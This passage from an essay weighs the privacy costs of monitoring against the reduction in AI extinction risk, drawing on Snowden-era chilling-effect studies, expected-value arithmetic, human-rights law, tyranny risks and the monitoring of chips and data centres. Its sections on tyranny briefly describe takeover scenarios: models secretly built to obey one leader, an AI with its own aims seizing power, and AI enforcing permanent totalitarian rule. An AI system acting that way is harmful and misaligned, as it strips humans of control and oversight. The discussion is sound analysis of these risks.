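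A simple average can mislead if readership was already changing, so Penney also fitted an interrupted time series, a regression that estimates the trend before an event, any sudden change when it happens, and any change in the trend afterwards. It showed an immediate drop of more than 30 per cent. The page on Hamas had a large influence on this result because its readership surged during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that page, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. Traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15 per cent that June. Allowing for this, Penney attributes roughly 10 percentage points of the drop to other causes.

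He then compared the 30 articles that raised the greatest privacy concerns with articles on domestic security agencies, which people have less reason to avoid. Views of the first group fell by 26 per cent. Views of the 25 security articles showed no clear fall, but once he removed two articles with extreme months, views of the remaining 23 fell by 19 per cent. He describes this fall as statistically insignificant, but his table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which would normally count as significant. After correcting for the tendency of each month to resemble the one before, the fall is only about 7 per cent and indistinguishable from chance. Views of the terrorism articles still fell by 25 per cent after the same correction, so the contrast remains, though it is less clear than the main figures suggest.

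The view counts also do not show where readers lived or whether they read the same material elsewhere. If the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 led people to read about bombs that spring, part of the June drop may have been a return to normal.

The companion study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015), tracked Google searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures that included how likely it was to get a user into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, Google's search index fell by roughly 10 per cent for the terms rated most likely to cause such trouble. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell.

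Google publishes only a relative index, not the number of searches, so nobody can tell how many searches people gave up. The findings changed between versions of the study. Penney cites the study as finding a fall of 5 per cent, while StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described an early version in which the effect appeared in the United States but not elsewhere. StatsChat called that effect "small but definite" and complained that the press had wildly exaggerated it.

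Other evidence suggests that most people barely reacted. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, examined American users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The share searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the first reports. Use of Tor, a network that hides what its users are browsing, rose by up to 10 per cent for three weeks, or no more than 15,000 extra people. The birth of a British prince that July attracted far more interest. These findings are compatible with the other two studies, which measured how many people avoided sensitive topics rather than how many sought protection. Avoiding a topic takes no effort or technical skill, so it may be the more common response.

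All three studies depend on a single historical event. Festic, Buchi and colleagues instead ran an experiment, showing 827 people accounts of data surveillance at random points over six weeks. After reading an account, participants felt less comfortable sharing opinions, looking things up and disclosing information than they did at other times. But those who read more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who read fewer, which suggests that the effect wears off or does not build up.

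How much privacy a reduction in risk can justify probably also depends on what the authorities can do to people. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan in which perceived surveillance discouraged political expression. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) treats surveillance, the authority's tolerance of dissent and the severity of punishment as separate causes of self-censorship. It cites Hong Kong, where a new security law made the government less tolerant and the penalties harsher. Twitter users there deleted old posts, restricted their accounts and moved away from political subjects.

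Fear of punishment cannot be the whole explanation, though, since nobody was prosecuting people for reading Wikipedia. In a later book, Penney argues that people who feel watched conform to the group, often without deciding to. In an interview (Hendrix 2026, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*), he names four things that strengthen this effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules, threats aimed at a particular person or group, and the power of whoever is watching. Most of these would be strongly present if a government scanned chatbot conversations against a secret list, but they would be nearly absent from a register of data-centre chips.

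The effect on society could be larger than the effect on any one person. Schneier, in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, argues that moral progress often begins with people privately doing what most others condemn. Gay relationships, for example, went from illegal to tolerated to accepted, and in the early stages people needed somewhere to meet unobserved. His other example, cannabis, is less convincing. The NSA's vast data collection did not stop several American states from legalising it, presumably because the NSA was not looking for cannabis smokers. This again suggests that the purposes and limits of surveillance matter at least as much as its quantity.

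None of this research quantifies how much worse surveillance makes people's lives, and it covers only reactions to surveillance that people know about. A government could reduce the chilling effect by keeping its system secret, but then nobody outside the government could check how it used its power.

### A break-even calculation

Someone who wants to weigh the loss of privacy against the risk of extinction has to assume a figure. Suppose that monitoring costs each person 1 per cent of a year's wellbeing every year, through caution, self-censorship, wrongful suspicion and so on. Suppose also that extinction would cost each living person 40 years of life. Monitoring then pays if

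reduction in the yearly probability of extinction × 40 years > 0.01 years.

Dividing 0.01 by 40 gives 0.00025, so monitoring has to cut the yearly risk by at least 1 in 4,000.

The required reduction of 1 in 4,000 is in absolute yearly risk. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, monitoring would have to remove a quarter of it. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, even a perfect system would not be worth having. The required reduction also depends on how much wellbeing monitoring is assumed to take away. It falls to 1 in 40,000 if the loss is 0.1 per cent of a year's wellbeing, and rises to 1 in 800 if the loss is 5 per cent. Any chance that the system would lead to permanent tyranny must be subtracted from the benefit.

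A much smaller reduction in risk can justify narrow monitoring. Suppose inspectors watched only 100,000 people who build the most capable models, and this lowered each person's wellbeing by 10 per cent. The loss would be 10,000 years of wellbeing a year, compared with 82 million for a system that lowers the wellbeing of all 8.2 billion people by 1 per cent. By the same calculation, monitoring the developers would be justified if it cut the yearly risk by about 1 in 33 million. If a government is already doing that, only the *further* reduction in risk can justify monitoring everyone else, and that reduction may be small.

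The calculation so far includes only people now alive. Many philosophers think extinction would be worse than the loss of those people alone, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. The table keeps the loss from monitoring at 1 per cent and changes only what a catastrophe destroys.

| What the catastrophe destroys | Years lost per living person | Yearly reduction needed |
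|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent of people now alive | 6 | 1 in 600 |
| Everyone now alive | 40 | 1 in 4,000 |
| A future that faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction every year | about 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A million years at the present population | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10¹⁶ future lives of a century each | about 120 million | about 1 in 12 billion |

The last row uses Bostrom's 2013 estimate of how many people could live on Earth while it remains habitable. He also gave far larger estimates that assume humanity spreads into space, and with those the required reduction in risk is practically zero.

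Many critics think this shows that the method is faulty. If reducing the risk by 1 in 12 billion is enough, then almost any intrusion is justified as long as someone can describe a way it might help. No one can measure probabilities that small, or even tell whether a given system would raise or lower the risk by that amount. The calculation would justify the High-tech Panopticon, but it would also justify banning all surveillance if there were a 1 in 12 billion chance that surveillance would cause the disaster. Defenders reply that the alternatives are strange too. Hayden Wilkinson, for example, has argued that anyone who refuses to let tiny chances of enormous value decide a question must accept conclusions that seem at least as bad.

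David Thorstad objects that people who think the risk of extinction is high tend to assume that humanity has an immense future if it survives the present danger. But if the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity can expect to last only about another 1,000 years, and the required reduction in risk is 1 in 100,000. An immense future depends on the risk being high now but soon becoming very low and staying there, which could be true but needs a separate argument.

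If nobody can remove the system once it exists, future generations bear its harms too. A permanent system that reduces the value of every life by 1 per cent also reduces the value of the future by 1 per cent, so it must raise humanity's overall chance of survival by about one percentage point to compensate. The size of the future doesn't change this threshold, because it scales the harm and the benefit equally. Counting future people is therefore a much better argument for surveillance that can be ended than for permanent surveillance.

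### Rights and their thresholds

Many people would reject this kind of calculation. On a rights-based view, people have a claim not to have strangers read their messages, and a government may not override it just because the total benefits would outweigh the harms. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described rights as "side constraints", meaning limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, however good the goal is. He left open whether people might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

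Threshold deontology, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended, holds that rights may not be overridden for ordinary gains in welfare but may be overridden to prevent a sufficiently bad harm. Larry Alexander objects that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand deaths, an act that is forbidden when it would save 999 people becomes permissible when it would save 1,000. Defenders can reply that many real boundaries are vague, and that extinction is clearly bad enough to cross the threshold.

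Threshold theorists, who allow privacy to be violated only to prevent a large enough harm, must also decide how likely that harm has to be, which is the harder question. If they simply multiply the harm by its probability, even a tiny chance of catastrophe will pass any threshold once they count future generations. Their view differs from an expected-value calculation only if it also requires the danger to be reasonably likely and reasonably specific. Most people already apply this standard to the police. They think an officer who hears screams may break down the door, but may not search every house in the country just because one in a million hides a murderer.

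On rights-based views, the strength of someone's objection to monitoring also depends on what they are doing. A company that trains a model it may not be able to control imposes a risk on everyone else, which weakens its objection to inspection. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash imposes no risk on anyone, so their objection is not weakened in this way.

Some rights theorists need not reject the figure of 1 in 4,000, however, because a person with 40 years left to live could accept that trade on their own behalf. The difficulty is that the trade would differ from person to person. Someone from a minority that the police already distrust might lose 10 per cent of a year's wellbeing, and would need a reduction of 1 in 400. An 85-year-old with six years left would need 1 in 600 for a loss of 1 per cent. An average loss of 1 per cent can also hide a system in which most people lose nothing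 and a few lose nearly everything.

### The human-rights test

Human-rights law offers a more developed way of making these judgements. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. More than 170 states are parties to it, including the United States. China has signed it but not ratified it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, interprets "arbitrary" to mean that even a lawful interference must be reasonable, and so necessary and proportionate. Lawyers usually divide the resulting test into four parts:

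1. **Legality.** A public law must authorise the interference, in terms clear enough for people to foresee when the authorities may use it.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The purpose must be one that can justify limiting a right, such as national security or saving lives.
3. **Necessity.** No less intrusive measure would achieve the aim.
4. **Proportionality.** The benefit must be great enough to justify the intrusion.

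Preventing an AI catastrophe is plainly a legitimate aim. Most of the disagreement would concern necessity and proportionality.

The leading European judgment on surveillance of whole populations is *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. After Snowden's disclosures, campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of international communications. The Court applied Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life and correspondence. It held that a state may decide that it needs bulk interception to find threats it does not yet know about, provided that there are "end-to-end safeguards".

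The Court divided interception into four stages: collecting communications, searching them with selectors such as an email address, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. It held that Article 8 applies throughout but the interference grows at each stage. It did not consider collecting messages and immediately discarding them a particularly significant interference. This position lies between Posner's and the view that the scanning itself is the main wrong. Britain lost because a government minister rather than an independent body had authorised the warrants, because the warrant applications did not state the categories of selectors, and because nobody had to approve in advance the selectors linked to particular people. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, complained that the majority had opened the way to an electronic Big Brother.

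The law is less suited to harms that are both speculative and enormous, because judges look for evidence of a threat rather than multiplying a small probability by an astronomical loss. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed governments to make companies retain data on everyone's calls and locations, but not what was said, when there is a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must have a time limit, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals might meet this standard, but the possibility that someone might invent a dangerous, as yet unknown technology almost certainly would not.

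Governments may also suspend some rights, including the right to privacy in Article 17, in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The Human Rights Committee expects such measures to be temporary. These rules are poorly suited to a danger that never goes away, or to a surveillance system that, as Bostrom argues, governments might have to build before the danger appears. The limits still seem right, because a government could always point to a vague danger if that were enough, and judges already tend to defer to governments on national security.

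Courts have sometimes required people who challenge surveillance to show more than speculative harm. As Penney recounts, the US Supreme Court held in 1972 that a "subjective 'chill'" was not enough of an injury to sue over, and in February 2013 it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance as too speculative, four months before Snowden's documents appeared. It would be odd to require proof that surveillance causes harm but accept conjecture that it prevents harm.

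### Why foreigners have less protection

Each state that joins the ICCPR promises to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long interpreted this to cover only people who meet both conditions, so it has no obligations under the treaty to foreigners abroad. The Human Rights Committee interprets it to include anyone within a state's power or effective control, even outside its territory.

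National laws often draw the same line. The American statute behind PRISM, as Congress passed it in 2008, allowed the NSA to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, but not to target Americans. The British law in *Big Brother Watch* gave extra protection to people known to be in the British Islands. The political reason for the distinction is probably that foreigners do not vote, but governments defend it by arguing that foreign intelligence is about foreigners and that a state has fewer other ways to investigate people it cannot arrest.

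Some courts have begun to extend privacy rights to people outside the country that is monitoring them. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court held that two men living outside Britain could rely on Article 8 when British agencies intercepted their messages in Britain.

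The gap between citizens' and foreigners' privacy rights matters more for a global regime than for an ordinary intelligence agency. About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States, so if American chatbot companies sent their alerts to an American agency, almost everyone monitored could be a foreigner with weaker rights. States could also watch each other's citizens and exchange the results, and each could truthfully say that it had not spied on its own people. A global regime would need to protect everyone it observes equally, whatever their nationality.

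### A test of unacceptable intrusion

Several features make monitoring worse according to the theories, the evidence and the law, though these do not yield a single number for how much loss of privacy a reduction in risk can justify. The features can serve as a test for any proposed system. In this test, a *false positive* is an innocent person or activity that a monitoring system flags as dangerous.

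| Question | The intrusion is unacceptable if |
|---|---|
| Who is observed? | The system observes the general public without good evidence of a specific danger that ordinary users could cause |
| What do humans see? | Staff can look through private material without a specific alert and independent approval |
| Is there a less intrusive means? | Another measure would reduce the risk about as much |
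| Is the power reversible? | The people who run the system can extend its purpose or its life without outside consent |
| What remedy do the wrongly flagged have? | A false positive cannot get an independent body to review the case, correct the record and order compensation |

A system that scans everyone but reveals only one narrow fact may be easier to justify than one that lets officials read the correspondence of a thousand people. Stronger evidence of a grave danger can justify observing more people or letting humans see more about them, as it does when a court grants a search warrant.

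The other three conditions should hold however large the danger is. If a milder measure works as well, the harsher one saves no additional people. If the power is irreversible, the harm it does grows with the size of the future it is supposed to protect. Giving innocent people a remedy barely reduces a system's ability to catch guilty ones.

Security officials may object that remedies and outside control would reveal what the system looks for. This concern is valid, but it mostly limits how much the authorities can disclose. In *Big Brother Watch* the Court accepted that a state need not notify everyone whose messages it intercepts, if anyone who suspects interception can complain to an independent body with access to the secret files. Judges can also approve each change to a search list while the list stays secret from the public.

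## Surveillance as a cause of permanent tyranny

A monitoring regime built to prevent human extinction could cause a different existential catastrophe, a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Such a tyranny is existential because it never ends. In an interview with Florence Read of UnHerd, Bostrom pointed out that civilisations have collapsed before and others have risen later, so even a terrible collapse might leave humanity's prospects intact. A worldwide surveillance state with no way out would damage those prospects permanently.

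The argument that monitoring could lead to such a tyranny has three premises:

1. Pervasive surveillance removes the usual ways in which tyrannies end.
2. AI lets a ruler watch and control a population without the help of large numbers of loyal people.
3. If the regime is global, no outside country remains to defeat it, or to show its subjects that life could be better.

The people who set up the system need not have bad intentions. It is enough that someone with bad intentions later takes it over.

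### How tyrannies have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan finds that popular revolt had little to do with the end of the worst regimes. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then softened the system because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Communist rule was very secure even while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so Caplan rejects the common view that the Soviet and Maoist systems changed because they had become unworkable.

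He thinks new leaders lost faith mainly because they could see other countries. Senior officials travelled and saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops learning from the rest of the world and eventually becomes weak enough for its neighbours to remove. Officials in a totalitarian world state would have no other country to compare it with, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

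Caplan's history supports the third premise much better than the first. He thinks better surveillance by itself "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, without a camera in every home. The people who threatened the system were secret sceptics inside the ruling party, and cameras cannot show what an official privately believes. Caplan suggested that brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify them.

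Caplan wrote this long before modern language models existed. Bostrom told Read that a government with access to everyone's communications could now use AI to analyse all their political opinions and get a good idea of what each person intends to do. If a party used this on its own members, it would have a cheap version of the screening Caplan had in mind. The method would miss a sceptic who never wrote anything revealing. But Mikhail Gorbachev spent more than thirty years in the Communist Party before he led it, and it would be hard to hide one's views from that kind of scrutiny for so long.

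A dictator's death would still create a chance for the tyranny to end. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how AI might remove that chance. The dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network, instruct it to pursue the same goals for ever, and use error-correcting copies to stop those goals from drifting. Nobody knows how to build a system that would do this reliably.

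### Ruling without loyal people

In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 of East Germany's 16.4 million people, and a larger number of informants. At the same ratio of staff to population, a world state would need about 45 million officers. Some would be lazy, and others would sympathise with the people they were watching.

Until recently, governments could collect far more data than they could read. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that the NSA had more data than it could handle when Snowden exposed the agency. London is full of cameras, but hardly anyone watches the recordings. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that people still enjoy their liberties only through "the good fortune of incompetence". Language models can read the data and watch the recordings.

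Rulers also need people to enforce their orders. The coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. The paper also warns that someone could secretly build such loyalty into a model that others use, or that a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

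Such a leader would run a considerable risk of losing power to the AI itself. A reply in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and may have no people left who could control it. An AI system with its own aims could then take over. The dangers of tyranny and of losing control of AI therefore overlap.

### Weighing one catastrophe against the other

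Monitoring reduces the overall danger only if

*e* × *r* > *t* × *v*

where

- *e* is the probability of extinction without monitoring,
- *r* is the share of that probability that monitoring removes,
- *t* is the probability of permanent tyranny that monitoring adds, and
- *v* is how bad that tyranny would be compared with extinction, so that *v* = 1 means equally bad.

The probabilities must cover the same period, such as a century. The inequality leaves out the everyday harm to privacy, which also counts against surveillance.

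Suppose that *e* is 10 per cent, the figure that the philosopher Toby Ord gave for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century, according to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). Suppose also that monitoring removes three-tenths of the risk, and that permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction. Monitoring then reduces the risk by 10 × 0.3 = 3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 gives 6, so monitoring is worth having only if it adds less than 6 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny.

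That limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If *e* is 1 per cent, the limit falls to 0.6 points. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, it is 3 points. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If *v* is 1.5, for example, the limit is 2 points.

The answer also depends on whether the tyranny is literally permanent. Suppose it lasts 1,000 years, life under it is worth nothing, and humanity would otherwise have a million good years. The tyranny then destroys a thousandth of the future's value, so *v* is 0.001 and even a certainty of tyranny would pass the test. Few people would accept that result, since some forty generations would live under the regime. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would give a much higher *v*, because the tyranny would last for the rest of those people's lives.

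People disagree about whether any regime could be permanent. A forum post titled *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* asks for a plausible account of one that lasts more than a hundred generations. One reply suggests that the state could read people's minds or use genetic engineering to make them docile. These are only possibilities, but it would be rash to rule them out over thousands of years.

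### Narrow and broad monitoring

The result of the inequality depends on the kind of monitoring. The table keeps *e* at 10 per cent and *v* at 0.5. The values of *r* are invented to show the method. Each row includes the monitoring in the rows above it.

| What the regime watches | Assumed *r* | Limit on total *t* | Extra *t* allowed for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and large data centres | 0.15 | 3 points | 3 points |
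| Developers' models and staff | 0.20 | 4 points | 1 point |
| Everyone's conversations with chatbots | 0.25 | 5 points | 1 point |
| Homes, streets and private devices | 0.30 | 6 points | 1 point |

The last column matters most, because each step must remove enough further risk to justify it. Cameras in people's homes meet that test by only 1 point, and they are also what a tyrant would most want. A secret police force looking for dissidents would find a record of everyone's conversations far more useful than a list of who owns AI chips.

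Different assumptions could favour broader monitoring. If most of the danger came from individuals making germs at home with open-weight models, the monitoring in the first two rows would remove little of it, and that in the last row might remove a great deal.

Factors other than breadth also affect *t*. The writer Robert Wright asks whether people would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". He imagines international inspectors who search a freezer for anthrax only when evidence points to its owner, which is targeted surveillance. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because the world government that employs the inspectors might become totalitarian, and no free countries would then be left outside it.

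He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25 per cent if it fell to one. Taken at face value, the difference of nearly 25 points implies that monitoring would use up the worked example's entire 6-point limit if it made a single world state about 24 percentage points more likely.

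Those figures don't support strong conclusions, since they cover a thousand years and Caplan did not claim that unification alone would cause the whole difference. But they suggest that it matters who runs a global regime. A single world authority with its own police has no rival, while governments that inspect one another under a treaty remain rivals, and any of them can leave.

### What happened to two counter-terrorism programmes

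Governments may also extend a monitoring system after building it. Two well-documented cases come from the United States' response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and independent officials examined the results of both.

In the first, the NSA collected records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls, showing who had called whom, when and for how long. From 2006 it relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. The government persuaded a secret court that practically everyone's records were relevant. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Ball, who worked on the Snowden stories for the *Guardian*, writes that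 the only result the NSA could cite from its mass collection was finding one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab.

That is a fair verdict on the telephone records but too harsh on the NSA's other programmes. In July 2014 the same board found that collecting foreigners' communications under the 2008 law behind PRISM had helped the government discover and disrupt specific terrorist plots.

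This second, more useful programme is also the clearer case of function creep. Congress authorised it for spying on foreigners, but the FBI can search some of the messages it collects, including messages to and from Americans. A court opinion that the government released in May 2023 showed that the FBI had searched the data improperly more than 278,000 times. Its staff had looked up people arrested during the racial-justice protests of 2020 and, in one batch, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

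Neither case ended in tyranny. Congress stopped the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, after a leak, a critical official report and a public debate. Correcting a global regime would require equivalents of all three, but a ruler who could read every journalist's messages would probably have caught the leaker. Still, function creep is common and permanent tyranny has never happened, so evidence of function creep does not show that permanent tyranny is likely.

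### State surveillance with AI in 2026

On 3 November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how intelligence agencies use AI, with Britain as its main example. It found that agencies appear to use AI to analyse vast amounts of public and private data. The software can probably infer people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets. British governments have exempted the intelligence agencies from many of their AI rules.

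Much of this is inference, because the agencies work in secret and Privacy International had to piece its account together from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches. The study is good evidence that agencies want these abilities and are paying for them, but much weaker evidence of how well they work. In one of its examples, a counter-terrorism purpose led the US authorities to examine political speech. Under a programme called "Catch and Revoke", the government reportedly used AI in early 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts and find perceived supporters of Hamas, whose visas it could cancel.

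A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has been much more public. The department was using Anthropic's model Claude on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it told the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

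The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports. But federal agencies can legally buy bulk data about people, for example, and Ball describes how they could use it to identify the owners of anonymous accounts. "All lawful uses" might therefore include much that an ordinary person would call mass surveillance.

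On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

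The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation rested on a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that any replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same treatment.

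Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would. Neither ruling settles how far the government may go in using AI to watch Americans.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon bears on the premise that AI lets rulers do without loyal people. Soldiers who refuse an order can stop it from being carried out, but when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had a deal with a competitor within hours of cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic's restriction was also only contractual. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. However, Anthropic was able to sue the government and win one of its cases, which would be unlikely under a tyranny.

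### The danger of leaving AI unmonitored

AI could concentrate power without any monitoring regime, so leaving AI unmonitored may not be the safe choice even for people who fear a surveillance state. 80,000 Hours notes that the first state to obtain superintelligent AI might be able to dominate the others, perhaps by threats alone. The scenarios in *AI-enabled coups* could also happen without a global surveillance system. If outsiders cannot examine a company's most capable model, they cannot find out whether it secretly obeys the chief executive.

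The inequality can include this. Let *c* be the chance that unmonitored AI leads to permanent tyranny, and *s* the share of that chance that monitoring removes. Monitoring is then worth having if

*e* × *r* + *c* × *s* × *v* > *t* × *v*.

With *c* at 5 per cent and *s* at 0.4, the limit on *t* in the worked example rises from 6 points to 8.

This reply is a strong argument for monitoring AI developers and governments that use their models, but it gives almost no support to monitoring the public. Reading citizens' messages would not uncover a hidden loyalty in a company's model, and it would give whoever seized power a surveillance system that was already running.

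Caplan doubted that a technological lead could produce a world government in this way, because he thought modern communications made it very unlikely that the country with the breakthrough could keep a monopoly long enough. If he is right, *c* is small. He advised leaving individuals free to use new technology and scrutinising governments heavily, which is roughly the reverse of the High-tech Panopticon.

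### Guesses about tyranny

The argument is weakest in its estimates of *t*. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. That calculation includes a guess that a dictator who tried to make a regime permanent, and had the technology to do it, would have a 5 per cent chance of success. Caplan's 5 per cent is for a different event over a much longer period. Both sources also estimate the total risk, whereas *t* is only the risk that monitoring adds.

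We can't get a better number from history. Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because the events were so closely connected, and no totalitarian government has ever ruled the world. He doesn't take his own figure very seriously either. He wrote on his blog, Bet On It, that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility, and that anyone who read his chapter and feared for their own future was taking him too seriously.

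The estimates of *e* and *r* are also guesses, so both sides of the inequality are uncertain. For the High-tech Panopticon, someone could reasonably put *t* at 1 point or at 20, and the system would pass the test at 1 and fail it at 20. A chip register is easier to judge. It would have to add 3 points to the chance of permanent tyranny to fail the test in the table, and a list of data-centre owners seems unlikely to do that unless governments later used it to justify watching everyone else.

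## Monitoring chips, data centres and developers

Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in them, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that feeds the processor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that governments could track new chips fairly easily. They add that China is developing its own supply chain, which would also need monitoring.

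The chips are also expensive and use a lot of power. The H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison, cost about $30,000 in 2025 and draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. Ten thousand of them cost about $300 million and need as much electricity as a small town. A seller can also refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, who cannot copy them as they could copy a program. Sastry and colleagues call this property "excludability".

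### From sales records to workload monitoring

The least intrusive way to find chips is to ask the companies that sold them. A few years of sales records from chip designers and server builders would show who bought what, and nearly all the buyers would be organisations. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of these records instead of reading all of them. The main weakness is smuggling, which Scher and colleagues estimate had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

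Satellites and electricity data can find large sites without anyone's cooperation. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s has a big footprint, its own substation and a lot of waste heat. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so this method would produce false positives, and inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody had converted it into a data centre. Such a visit would take up an afternoon of a factory manager's time, but it wouldn't put any private person under suspicion. Satellites are only somewhat useful for finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, and they can't find one of 100.

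A company can also rent chips instead of buying them. Cloud providers could check who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, moved certain chip exports to China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). As a condition, it required buyers to screen remote users, and exporters to list those located in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Checks like these reveal names and ownership but not what the customer is computing. They would affect private individuals only if they applied to small rentals.

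Chips could also report their own location. Existing AI chips would need new firmware (the low-level software built into a device) to do this, and their owners could decline to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the firmware with security updates, but owners who object to tracking might then skip the security fixes too. The researchers doubt that location reporting would withstand a determined government, so they treat it as a supplement that works mainly against smugglers and individuals. Tracking chips in a data centre would reveal nothing about anyone's private life, but tracking one in a home workstation would reveal its owner's address.

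Inspections are more intrusive and more conclusive, because inspectors inside a building can see whether it is a data centre. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The council that orders these "challenge inspections" would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although refusing would look suspicious.

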